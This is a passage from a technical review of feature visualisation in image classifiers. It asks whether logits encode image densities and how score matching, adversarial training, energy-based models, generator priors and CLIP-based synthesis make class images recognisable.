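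Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had found similar dimensions without starting from noise. They start from a training photograph of a different class and let the search move in only d randomly chosen directions. They find the smallest d at which the search reaches 50% confidence and take D − d as the dimension of the class region. This estimate relies on the fact that two flat surfaces in random positions in D-dimensional space generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least D. In a three-dimensional room, for example, a line generally meets a plane but misses another line. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

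This method also depends on distance, because it measures how large the region appears from the starting image. A small region nearby can therefore count as high-dimensional. Together, the two studies are good evidence that confident regions lie close to almost everything, but weaker evidence about how much space they fill.

The trends in the two studies also differ. Fort and colleagues found higher dimensions in networks that were wider, had more training data or coped better with noise and other corruptions, and lower dimensions in networks trained on random labels. Salvatore and colleagues found lower dimensions in networks that resist worst-case changes, which is a different kind of robustness. In the 2022 study, averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. A low dimension therefore doesn't by itself show that a class region resembles the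 real images of its class.

### From confidence to density

Both studies measure p(y|x), which does not depend on g. A network whose logits contained a perfect density of photographs could therefore have the same confident regions. It would give noise a confident label but a negligible density. Neither study can rule out such a network for arbitrary logits.

They reveal more about networks trained with weight decay, in which the average logit is roughly the same for every image. If it is exactly the same, the class probabilities also determine the shared term:

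log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) = −(1/K) Σ_j log p(j|x) + constant

Under the density reading, the left side is log p(x) + log Z. The right side is lowest when all K classes are equally likely, and it rises as the network gives all classes but one ever smaller probabilities. The implicit density of such a network therefore measures its certainty. With ten classes, an image that gets 99.99% for one class has a logit for that class at least 10.3 higher than an image for which all ten are equally likely, so its class density is nearly 29,000 times as high, whether it is a digit or a fooling image.

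Samples from this density would almost all be noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose, cautiously, that the surrounding pixels in a photograph narrow each value to half its range. Photographs then fill about 2^−3,072 of image space. To contain as much probability as the rest of the space, they would need an average density 2^3,072 times as high, or a log-density about 2,129 higher. But a photograph that gets 95% for one class, with the rest split equally among the other nine, has a log-density only 2.4 higher than an image that gets 10% for every class. A gap of 2,129 would require the other classes to have typical probabilities below 10^−1,000.

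A defender of the density reading could reply that the logits may be wrong only in scale. If the true log-density were several hundred times the logit, plus a constant, both would peak at the same image, and activation maximisation would still find the mode of the real density.

Karczewski and colleagues found that the modes of densities learned from photographs tend to be plainer than photographs, whereas activation maximisation on a classifier without an image prior tends to end in high-frequency noise. Srinivas and Fleuret found that an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier gave higher scores to noisy copies of photographs than to the originals, and rescaling the scores cannot reverse that order.

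### What the logits retain about an image

A classifier can be a poor density model and still retain a lot of information about each image. Patel and colleagues trained a network to classify computer-rendered objects such as cats and cars, and found that they could also read an object's location, pose and lighting from the network's layers with a linear decoder.

Much of the detail in a photograph reaches a classifier's logits. Teterwak and colleagues trained a generator to reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel photographs (12,288 values) from the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier. Its reconstructions of new photographs generally kept the colours, textures and background, but lost the left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects and often their number. The researchers suggest that orientation and position disappear because the classifiers were trained on mirrored and shifted copies of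 each photograph.

They also compared a robust ResNet-152 with a standard one. Four people judged 64 pairs of reconstructions and chose the robust network's as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The robust network's reconstructions were also closer on an automatic measure of perceptual distance (0.31, compared with 0.38 for the standard network).

Some of the reconstructions' quality comes from the generator, which had learned from ImageNet what photographs look like and could fill in missing detail. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) shows this more clearly. It uses a separately trained diffusion model to produce a 256-pixel image whose logits match those of a given photograph. Many images share those logits, so any particular detail may come from the diffusion model. With 40 logits for facial attributes such as high cheekbones, the reconstructed faces matched the originals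 on 92.3% of the attributes, but the logits encode those same attributes.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) provides evidence that does not depend on realistic reconstructions. It tests whether a model's largest logits predict details other than the target, such as the number or colour of background objects. The two largest logits reveal little about these details, but a modest number of the largest logits can often predict them better than chance.

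The choice of decoder also affects comparisons between networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies black-and-white patches of three by three pixels. These have at most 512 patterns, so the information an encoder retains about them can be calculated exactly. The quality of the recovered patches had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the retained information when the best possible decoder was used, but only 0.85 with a linear decoder. When random encoders were compared with encoders trained on a task, the linear decoder identified the one that retained more information in only 67.8% of cases, against 90.1% for the best decoder. With encoders trained for reconstruction instead, both decoders were right in 98.6% of cases. Part of the gap between robust and standard classifiers could therefore come from differences in how easily a generator can decode their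 logits.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the implicit density is accurate. Suppose one logit equalled the average brightness of the image. Anyone could read the brightness from it exactly, but the density obtained from that logit would peak at a completely white image, even if such images are rare among photographs.

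## Which training methods make the images recognisable, and why?

An ordinary classifier's implicit density matches real photographs poorly. If feature visualisations show this density, improving the match should make them more recognisable, and worsening it should make them less recognisable. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network in the ordinary way and three with an extra term in the loss.

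### Score matching and its opposite

Score matching fits a density to data by comparing gradients, so it never needs the normalising constant. For a class y, it minimises the average over real images of

½ ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇ log p_data(x|y)‖²

Nobody knows the second gradient, but integration by parts removes it. Apart from a constant, the average equals

E[ tr(∇²f_y(x)) + ½ ‖∇f_y(x)‖² ]

The first term, the trace, adds up the second derivatives of the logit, one for each pixel value. It is negative where the logit curves downwards in most directions. Minimising the whole expression therefore favours downward curvature and a gentle slope at each real image, which puts the image near a local peak of the logit.

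The trace is expensive to compute exactly, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimate it by adding a little random noise v, with standard deviation σ, to the image:

tr(∇²f_y(x)) ≈ (2/σ²) E[ f_y(x + v) − f_y(x) ]

This takes one extra pass through the network, and the term then simply favours a lower logit when noise is added to the input. On its own the loss has no minimum, because the network can keep lowering it by sharpening a spike of density on each training image. A small penalty on the square of the trace prevents this. The method also replaces ReLU with a smooth version, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has no curvature to train.

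Anti-score-matching rewards a high trace instead, up to a limit of 1,000, so noise should raise the logit. The last variant, gradient-norm regularisation, penalises only ‖∇f_y(x)‖² and has no curvature term.

To compare the networks, random images were changed to increase the logit of each class, then given to a separately trained classifier. The GAN-test score is the share of these images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

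| Training | Accuracy on photographs | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The changes go in the predicted direction. Image quality follows classification accuracy only loosely, since the anti-score-matched network classifies photographs better than the score-matched one but produces far worse images. None of the images was realistic, although those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were smoother and less noisy. The GAN-test score measures only whether another classifier can identify the class, and even the ordinary network scored well above the 1% expected from guessing.

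Srinivas and Fleuret also checked the density directly by computing exp(f_y(x + η) − f_y(x)) for noise η of increasing strength. This is the density of a noisy photograph divided by that of the original, and it should be far below one if the density models photographs well. The ordinary network gave noisy copies a higher density than the originals. Anti-score-matching made this problem worse, and the other two penalties reduced it. The result only weakly confirms that score matching improves the density, because the trace estimate already trains the network on almost the same difference.

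### Why did the gradient penalty do better?

The gradient penalty is score matching without the term that makes real images peaks of the density. Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised that it scored higher. They inferred that gradient-penalised networks model the density implicitly, but did not explain why.

The one-pixel example suggests a different explanation. Its three models made the same decisions, but only model 1 contained the true density of the data. The table gives both losses for class B for these models and for a fourth, which uses the log-probability of each class as its logit and also makes the same decisions.

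| Model | f_B | Score-matching loss | Gradient penalty, ½E[(f_B′)²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −(x − 1)²/2 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | x − 10(x + 3)² | 3,300.5 | 3,320.5 |
| 4 | log σ(2x) | −0.22 | 0.22 |

Model 1 has the lowest score-matching loss, as expected. But model 4 has the lowest gradient penalty, and its implicit density is completely flat.

The same thing happens with any number of pixels and classes. Keep the decision rule fixed, assume that its probabilities are correct, and add a function g to every logit. The average penalty at an image x is then proportional to

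Σ_y p(y|x) ‖∇f_y(x) + ∇g(x)‖²

which is smallest when

∇g(x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) ∇f_y(x) = −∇ log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The best g therefore cancels the shared term that would be log p(x) under the density reading. Each logit then equals the log-probability of its class plus a constant, at least near the images that the penalty covers.

The penalty also changes the decision rule by making the probabilities vary more gradually with the image, which may be why the pictures are clearer. If so, the experiment is evidence against density alignment as the main cause, because a penalty that tends to flatten the density produced better images than one designed to fit it.

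Score matching may also have done worse simply because it is hard to do well. It lowered accuracy by almost six points, compared with 1.4 for the gradient penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret calculate that their shortcut can add up to 4‖∇f_y‖²/σ² to the variance of a one-sample trace estimate, at least for quadratic functions, which is large when σ is small. They also found settings that gave better score-matched networks than the one in the table.

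All three penalties act on the whole gradient of a logit, so they change both g and the decision rule. A cleaner test would change g while keeping the decision rule fixed.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier robust, and in practice it resembles a gradient penalty. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, write it as

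min over weights of E[ max over x̃ near x of L(x̃, y) ]

where L is the cross-entropy loss. For each training photograph x, the program looks for the altered image x̃ that raises the loss most while staying within a distance ε. It usually takes a few steps along the gradient of the loss and moves the image back whenever it goes beyond the limit. The program then updates the weights so that the network classifies x̃ correctly. For small ε the highest loss in range is about L(x, y) + ε‖∇L(x, y)‖, so the method roughly penalises the input-gradient of the loss.

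Tsipras and colleagues noticed that, as an unexpected benefit, the input-gradients of these networks highlighted features a person would associate with the class. Researchers now call these perceptually aligned gradients. Santurkar and colleagues built on this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), where they generated images of a class by activation maximisation. Grathwohl and colleagues describe how similar searches on robust classifiers can also fill in missing parts of a picture or turn an object of one class into another.

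Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and altered the image to raise the probability of "car" above 90% in three kinds of network. With the ordinary classifier, the result was still unstructured noise. With the robust classifier, the images had some structure but did not look real. Parts of cars were visible only with a network that they had also trained as a density model.

The search in this comparison maximised the probability, which does not depend on g, so the improvement from adversarial training came through the decision rule. This fits the training objective, a cross-entropy on altered photographs, which depends only on probabilities and so leaves g as free as ordinary training does. The shared part, g, may still matter when the target is a logit, since Teterwak and colleagues found that sharpening a photograph shifted a robust network's logits together much more than an ordinary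 network's.

Published scores for robust classifiers depend heavily on where the search starts. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 15.12 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The searches started from photographs of other things, not from noise. For ConvNeXt-L, a much larger robust network, the paper lists an FID of 44.46 after zero steps, apparently the score of the unaltered starting photographs.

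Jiang and colleagues report a more extreme case on CIFAR-10. One robust classifier has an FID of 30.74 when the search starts from images built from the principal components of the data, and 177.92 when it starts from the images they used for every other method.

### Density alignment or off-manifold robustness?

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) explains the images in terms of density. It describes adversarial examples as images close to real ones but with high energy, and so low density. Adversarial training lowers their energy and leaves the energy flat around the data. In line with this, an ordinary classifier could also generate images after training on photographs with random noise added, although noise finds high-energy images less efficiently.

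Jiang and colleagues measured how much adversarial training flattens the learned density. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a small attack changed the energy of a photograph by 10.18 on average, which corresponds to a density ratio of about 26,000. After adversarial training, the average change was 1.46, a ratio of about four. But a flatter density is not necessarily more accurate, because adding noise to a photograph should lower its density enormously under the true distribution of photographs.

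In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation that does not require a density model. They assume that photographs lie on a thin, curved surface in image space, called a manifold. Moving along the manifold turns one photograph into another, for example by tilting an object, and moving off it adds static. They call a network off-manifold robust if moving an image off the manifold changes the network's output much less than moving it along the manifold.

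For a little random noise u, the output changes by about ∇f·u. Averaging the square gives σ²‖∇f‖² for all the noise and σ²‖∇f_off‖² for the part that leaves the surface, where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient at right angles to it. The ratio of the two effects is therefore

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

A network is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the image manifold, and such a gradient looks like a plausible change to a photograph.

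This equivalence doesn't explain why robust training has that effect, since the usual penalties apply equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss makes their effect uneven. The network's output has to change along the surface, where one class turns into another, so penalising those changes reduces accuracy, whereas the network can become less sensitive to static without losing accuracy. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof of this.

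Their experiments support it. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robustness penalty, at increasing strengths, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Ordinary networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As the penalty grew, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it hardly changed. With very strong penalties, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

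Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment by comparing each network's input-gradients with the score of a diffusion model, using a metric that matches human judgements of similarity. The resemblance increased with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. The best-aligned networks were accurate and robust to off-manifold perturbations.

The diffusion model's score estimates ∇ log p(x|y), which is what a good input-gradient should be under the density reading. Most of this evidence therefore fits both explanations, but their predictions differ for backgrounds and noisy images.

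A density of bird photographs covers the sky as well as the bird, whereas the off-manifold account concerns only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero in all other parts, because changing them would not change the class probabilities. To test real networks, they added a letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. This result favours the off-manifold account, because a logit that tracked the density of these pictures should also fall when the "A" is damaged.

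It may not carry over to ImageNet, where the background often helps to predict the class. Srinivas and colleagues accept that when a dataset has many varied classes, its images may have no uninformative part to ignore.

On noisy images, the score (the gradient of the log density) should differ from the input gradient of an off-manifold robust network. Suppose that photographs are scattered around a flat sheet with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. At a distance of 0.2 from the sheet, the score has a component of 0.2/0.1² = 20 pointing straight back to the sheet, while the network should have almost no gradient in that direction. The two accounts agree on the sheet itself, because the score there has no component perpendicular to the sheet.

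The result about off-manifold robustness applies only to small changes near real images, so it can explain why a robust network has clear saliency maps, but not why activation maximisation, which usually starts from noise, should end with something like a dog. The search can get there only if the gradient points towards photographs even from far away, which the density reading also requires. Robust classifiers can remove noise from images to some extent, which suggests that their gradients partly do this.

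### Training the density directly

A joint energy-based model (JEM) is a classifier trained so that its implicit density fits real images. Grathwohl and colleagues train it to maximise log p(y|x) + log p(x) for every labelled photograph. The first term is the ordinary classification objective. To increase the second, each update raises log Σ_j exp(f_j) on real photographs and lowers it on images sampled from the network's own density, until the two sets have similar values.

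The sampling is a shortened form of Langevin sampling. Each training update runs 20 steps, starting mostly from images left over from earlier updates, with about one image in 20 starting afresh from noise. With the step size of 1 used here, correct Langevin sampling would add noise with a standard deviation of √2 at each step. This sampler uses a standard deviation of 0.01, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.00005. It is therefore very nearly activation maximisation applied to log p(x). Training corrects the network wherever this search leads to something unlike a photograph, which would very likely improve its feature visualisations.

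On CIFAR-10, JEM reached an accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. Most of the drop in accuracy came from leaving out batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. JEM's FID was 38.4, against about 25 for the best specialised generators listed in the paper. The 38.4 overstates the quality of JEM's images, because it covers only the tenth of the samples that the network classified most confidently.

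Within each class, the samples with the highest density showed a centred object on a white background, which is consistent with the plain modes that Karczewski and colleagues found in diffusion models. The 100 densest samples overall were all cars. The sampler almost always produced frogs near the start of a run and cars after running for a long time.

Grathwohl and colleagues report that their networks regularly diverged during training, so they had to restart with different settings. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the experiment and reached 92.88% accuracy, close to the original, and an FID of 44.46. All four runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Within one epoch the loss grew at least a thousandfold, and in the two runs with complete records accuracy fell to between 12% and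 24%.

Two of these runs used a different sampler, which alternates plain gradient steps with noisy ones. It brought no consistent benefit, and using it to generate images from scratch made the FID about five points worse. Knopov also compared the densities that the networks gave to CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. In one run with the original sampler, the house numbers had the higher average density at five of the seven checkpoints, so even training directly on the density did not reliably give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher density.

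### Newer hybrids

Yin and colleagues' method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), alters an unrelated photograph over a fixed number of steps to increase log p(x), and trains the network to tell the result from real training images. This avoids Langevin sampling. DAT also includes ordinary adversarial training of the class probabilities. None of their runs diverged. The table gives accuracy under attacks that can make only a limited total change to each image.

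| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10: adversarial training only | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10: DAT, 40 steps | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10: DAT, 50 steps | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: adversarial training only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: DAT, 15 steps | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
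| ImageNet, ResNet-50: DAT, 30 steps | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |

With ConvNeXt-L, DAT reached an FID of 3.29 on ImageNet, about the same as the specialised image generator VAR-d16 (3.30). Its accuracy was 75.78%, compared with 78.25% for the same network after adversarial training alone. Longer searches during training produced better images but less accurate classifiers on both datasets. These images also start from photographs, so some of their realism may come from those photographs.

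As Yin and colleagues say, DAT does not learn the full density of photographs. At the ideal solution, log Σ_j exp(f_j) is the same for every real image, and each logit is the log-probability of its class. The network separates images from non-images but does not rank one photograph above another. The same arrangement of logits minimises the gradient penalty. Good class images therefore don't require an accurate density over photographs, but they seem to need a decision rule that varies smoothly and something that keeps the search among plausible images.

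Jiang and colleagues add two terms to adversarial training. One closes the energy gap between photographs and attacked photographs, and the other is the usual JEM density term, for log p(x). Adversarial training alone gave an FID of 173.53, although that run collapsed at epoch 41. Adding the energy-gap term lowered the FID to 42.57, and adding the density term as well lowered it only slightly further, to 39.67. The first FID may be so poor because the sampler in their training procedure climbs log p(x), which adversarial training alone does not constrain.

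Their best version classifies 90.39% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and 66.30% under attack, and its generated images have an FID of 27.42. The 66.30% is not comparable with the attack figures in the table, because their attacks limit the change to each pixel separately. The original JEM gets 4.28% under such attacks, compared with 40.5% under those in the table.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* compares networks with human judgement on six benchmarks, instead of measuring image quality. The researchers trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture and data, but varied the weight on log p(x) from zero to one and put the rest on log p(y|x). In one benchmark, volunteers had clicked on the parts of photographs that helped them recognise an object, and the researchers compared the clicks with the networks' saliency maps. On all six, a network with a mixed objective matched people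 best, often one with roughly equal weights.

The purely discriminative network's saliency maps were a poor match for human ones, which means that some training on the density helped. The purely generative network also did poorly, although it should have done best if density alignment were all that mattered. Its result is less informative, because its objective contains no labels to tie its logits to particular classes, so a poor match was likely whatever the explanation.

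### Which network does the image describe?

All these methods improve the images by changing the network, and the changed network makes different decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret's score-matched network is 5.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one, so the two disagree on at least 5.8% of the test photographs. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 96.10% accuracy, while nine adversarially trained ones of the same architecture reached between 82.25% and 87.74%. Each of the nine therefore gives at least 8% of the photographs a different label than the ordinary one does.

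Srinivas and Fleuret recommend against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. If there is no alternative, they advise using only gradient-penalised or score-matched networks, and one of their experiments suggests that these can also help to explain an ordinary network. They used the input-gradients of each of the four networks to choose the least important pixels in each photograph, replaced those pixels with the average colour, and tested the ordinary network on the altered photographs. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when they chose the pixels using gradients from the score-matched or gradient-penalised network than when they used its own.

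This result supports borrowing gradients from another network, but only narrowly, because any method that locates the object well would identify pixels that are safe to delete. A feature visualisation is supposed to show which features of the object a network uses, and the experiment does not test whether the two networks use the same ones.

The noise in an ordinary network's images is also informative, because the network responds to such patterns. The accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' ordinary classifier fell to zero under the attacks they used. Someone who checked the ordinary network by looking at a robust network's clean image of a "car" would miss this weakness.

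The objection does not apply if the robust network is the one in use. Yin and colleagues alter photographs by raising the same logits that DAT uses to classify, until it assigns them to another class. The altered images therefore show what would change that network's decision. They were closer to real photographs of the new class than those from RATIO, an earlier robust classifier, with an FID of 25.53 against 43.18 at a similar level of confidence. But DAT's training also rewards realistic results, so the decision may not depend on every convincing detail in an altered photograph.

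## How much of the image comes from the model and how much from the added prior?

Retraining a network can improve its feature visualisations, but they are then visualisations of a different network. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and get the realism from a separate model of photographs. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) does this by writing the joint distribution of image x and class y as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), then taking p(y|x) from the classifier and p(x) from the separate model.

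If the search maximises a logit, the density implicit in the logits affects the result too. Writing q(x) for the outside prior, the search climbs

exp(f_y(x)) q(x) ∝ p(y|x) · p_implicit(x) · q(x)

so a detail in the picture may come from the decision rule, the implicit density or the outside prior. Maximising the log-probability removes the implicit density, and the outside prior then supplies all the preference for plausible images.

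### Generators trained on photographs

In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped searching over pixels and searched over the inputs of an image generator G instead. G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its makers had trained it to run most of CaffeNet backwards. Given CaffeNet's activations for an ImageNet photograph, it had to reproduce both the photograph and its features, and fool a second network that learned to spot generated images. The search looks for

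h* = arg max [ s(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ]

with λ = 0.005, and keeps each number in the code within a range typical of photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to produce pictures that often contained one coherent object, whereas earlier methods had produced scattered fragments. They concluded that the classifier retains global structure even in its last layer. But their generator had also learned what whole objects look like, and they had chosen the settings that gave the best-looking pictures.

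One test of this objection used three networks, each trained on 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. The generator can therefore produce unnatural images when those images strongly activate the class being maximised.

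This does not show where the coherence in ordinary pictures comes from. Each test network had to distinguish intact photographs from altered ones, so its units had to respond to layout, colour or sharpness. An ordinary ImageNet classifier does not have to distinguish a whole dog from one with its parts shuffled. If its response does not depend on how the parts are arranged, the generator is likely to arrange them as in a photograph.

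The choice of generator also affects comparisons between networks. The images were best for CaffeNet, whose features the generator had learned to invert. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 is more accurate than GoogLeNet. This may be because the generator had not learned to invert these two networks' features, or because the networks are deeper, which can weaken the gradient.

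### Adding a realism term and noise

The first generator method produced little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept drawing a close-up of one plant on a green background, much like the photographs that activate the class most. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* addresses this with the three-term update given earlier (class, realism and noise), which for the code becomes

h_{t+1} = h_t + ε₁ ∇ log p(y|G(h_t)) + ε₂ (R(h_t) − h_t) + ε₃ ξ_t

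R is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise of standard deviation σ from its input. Its correction approximates the score:

∇ log p(h) ≈ (R(h) − h) / σ²

For example, if h follows a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, the best denoiser is R(h) = h/(1 + σ²). The right-hand side then equals −h/(1 + σ²), which approaches the true score, −h, as σ shrinks.

Bayes' rule gives equal weight to the gradients of log p(y|h), the class term, and log p(h), the realism term, but Nguyen and colleagues found that separate weights worked better. In one version, they gave the class term a weight of 1 and the realism and noise terms weights of 0.00001. The realism and noise terms then had little visible effect, and the images resembled those of the first method in quality and variety. Most of the realism evidently came from the generator, which produces every image regardless of the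 weights.

The best version uses the generator, together with the network it inverts, as the denoiser. Its images of cardoons varied about as much as randomly chosen photographs of cardoons. The classifier was the same throughout, so the lack of variety in the earlier images was not evidence that it had learned a narrow representation of the class.

### Generators steered by text

Newer methods use text-to-image diffusion models, which can generate a far wider range of scenes. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches over the prompt by adjusting a few vectors in the text input until the classifier gives the generated images the chosen label. These vectors need not correspond to real words. Each step uses fresh starting noise, so the prompt has to produce the label across many images.

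Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with the 2016 generator on CaffeNet. For "bee", the older generator drew bees, while DiffExplainer drew flowers with no bee. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer drew the US flag, and for "dog sled" it drew dogs, snow and trees but no sled. They conclude that the older generator can hide a classifier's biases because it draws only the kinds of image it learned from.

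The flowers suggest that CaffeNet can classify an image as "bee" when it contains no bee. They don't show that the bee is unimportant to the classifier, since the older method's bees also activated the class. The two priors led the search to different images that activate the same class, so either picture alone gives an incomplete account of what activates it.

Pennisi and colleagues also asked 100 computer science students how closely generated images resembled highlighted regions of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for images from an earlier method that altered photographs to strengthen a feature. The highlighted regions came from heatmaps of the network's activations, which are imprecise.

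*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence, a diffusion model draws the result, and the gradient of the classifier's log-probability steers the choice of words. This gradient was too weak alone, so *DEXTER* adds a second objective that rewards words that have worked well so far. The second objective raised the average success rate from about 12% to 75% when there were several blanks to fill.

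The comparison of prompts includes a control prompt containing only the class name. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that activated the intended class. The classifier relies on the object itself for the 15 "core" classes, and on things that accompany the object for the 15 "spurious" classes.

| Prompt | Core classes | Spurious classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 |
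| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| Caption of DiffExplainer's images | 47.7 | 33.2 |
| DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 |

For core classes, using the class name as the prompt worked almost as well as using DEXTER's prompts, even though writing the class name requires no information from the classifier. A realistic picture of a class that strongly activates the classifier can therefore show almost nothing about the classifier except that it recognises the class. DEXTER's 20-point advantage on spurious classes is better evidence that the classifier influenced the prompts, but it is uncertain because the scores had a standard deviation of more than 30 points across classes.

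### Direct Ascent Synthesis

A trained generator has seen photographs, so it can always add content of its own. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, avoid this by using no generator at all. They write the image as a sum of components of every size from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) ),  r = 1, …, 224

P_r is a small colour image of r by r pixels, which the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the components together to increase the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image and its embedding of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

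At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It adds up the gradients from three CLIP models of the same size and takes a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2. It works on a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels to leave room for the shifts, and crops the centre at the end. A run has 100 steps and takes seconds on one graphics processor.

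Fort and Whitaker removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Searching directly over pixels gave noise. Adding the shifts, the pixel noise and all three models gave some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the sum of components produced a natural-looking picture. They report that the shifts and noise are also necessary, but that one CLIP model is enough and the other two help only slightly.

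They conclude that discriminative models "encode substantially richer generative knowledge than previously recognized". As evidence, they note that the images' power spectrum, which gives the energy at each spatial frequency f, falls roughly as 1/f², as it does in photographs. The method can also reconstruct a photograph from CLIP's summary of it, which has only 512 numbers, and the result keeps much of the photograph's content, colour and style.

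### What does the sum of components contribute?

The spectrum is weak evidence, because the sum of components would produce something similar from random gradients. Let U_r stand for enlarging component r, and g for the gradient with respect to the full-size sum. The gradient for component r is then U_rᵀg, and one step with learning rate η changes the sum by

η Σ_r U_r U_rᵀ g

Each pixel of component r covers (224/r)² pixels of the full image and collects the gradient from all of them. A wave that repeats f times across the image fits only into components at least about 2f pixels wide, so it grows in proportion to

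Σ_{r ≥ 2f} (224/r)² ≈ 224² ( 1/(2f) − 1/224 )

For coarse waves this is roughly proportional to 1/f, and for the finest it falls faster. Energy is the square of amplitude, so even if the gradients were pure static, the spectrum would be close to 1/f² across the coarser waves. The calculation ignores the tanh and assumes a nearly blank starting image, but it uses nothing from CLIP except a gradient.

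Like the Fourier method, the sum can produce any image, because the 224×224 component could hold any image by itself. It describes 150,528 pixel values with about 11.3 million numbers and mainly affects which of them change fastest during optimisation. Fort and Whitaker also used it with an older style-transfer method that does not involve CLIP, and found fewer high-frequency artefacts than with raw pixels. This too suggests that the smoothness comes from the sum.

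Nothing in the sum of components distinguishes a volcano from a cathedral, so the volcano must come from CLIP. With the same settings, one text prompt produces a plume of ash over a landscape and another produces a winter street in Cambridge. CLIP therefore contains a good deal of information about what these scenes look like and how their parts fit together, and to that extent the claim that it has generative knowledge is right.

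It doesn't follow that CLIP contains a good density over images. Searching directly over pixels produces images that match the text very closely by CLIP's score but look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues found noise images whose similarity to a phrase was twice what photographs typically reach. CLIP's score is no higher for the volcano than for the noise images, so the search needs the components, shifts and added noise to reach the volcano.

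The experiments also don't establish the broader claim that every discriminative model has some latent ability to generate images. All the generated scenes come from CLIP models, which learn from captions and so have to represent much more of a scene than a label describes. Some CLIP models generated particularly poor images, and Fort and Whitaker found no obvious reason why.

### Controls that would separate the two

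*Direct Ascent Synthesis* has no comparison with an untrained network, which would be the simplest control. *Readout Representation* (2025) has two controls of a similar kind for feature inversion, which usually relies on an untrained image-drawing network as its prior. One removes the prior and searches over pixels. The other removes the network under study, which shows how far the prior alone cleans up a noisy image. Similar tests for Direct Ascent Synthesis could look like this:

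| Control | If the model supplies the property | If the sum of components supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace CLIP with an untrained copy | The 1/f² spectrum disappears | The spectrum stays |
| Use a single full-size image, but scale the steps for each frequency in the same way | – | The pictures stay equally natural |
| Train CLIP on photographs with equal energy at all frequencies | The pictures have a flat spectrum | The pictures still have a 1/f² spectrum |
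| Ask people to match pictures to a list of texts | They succeed | They guess |

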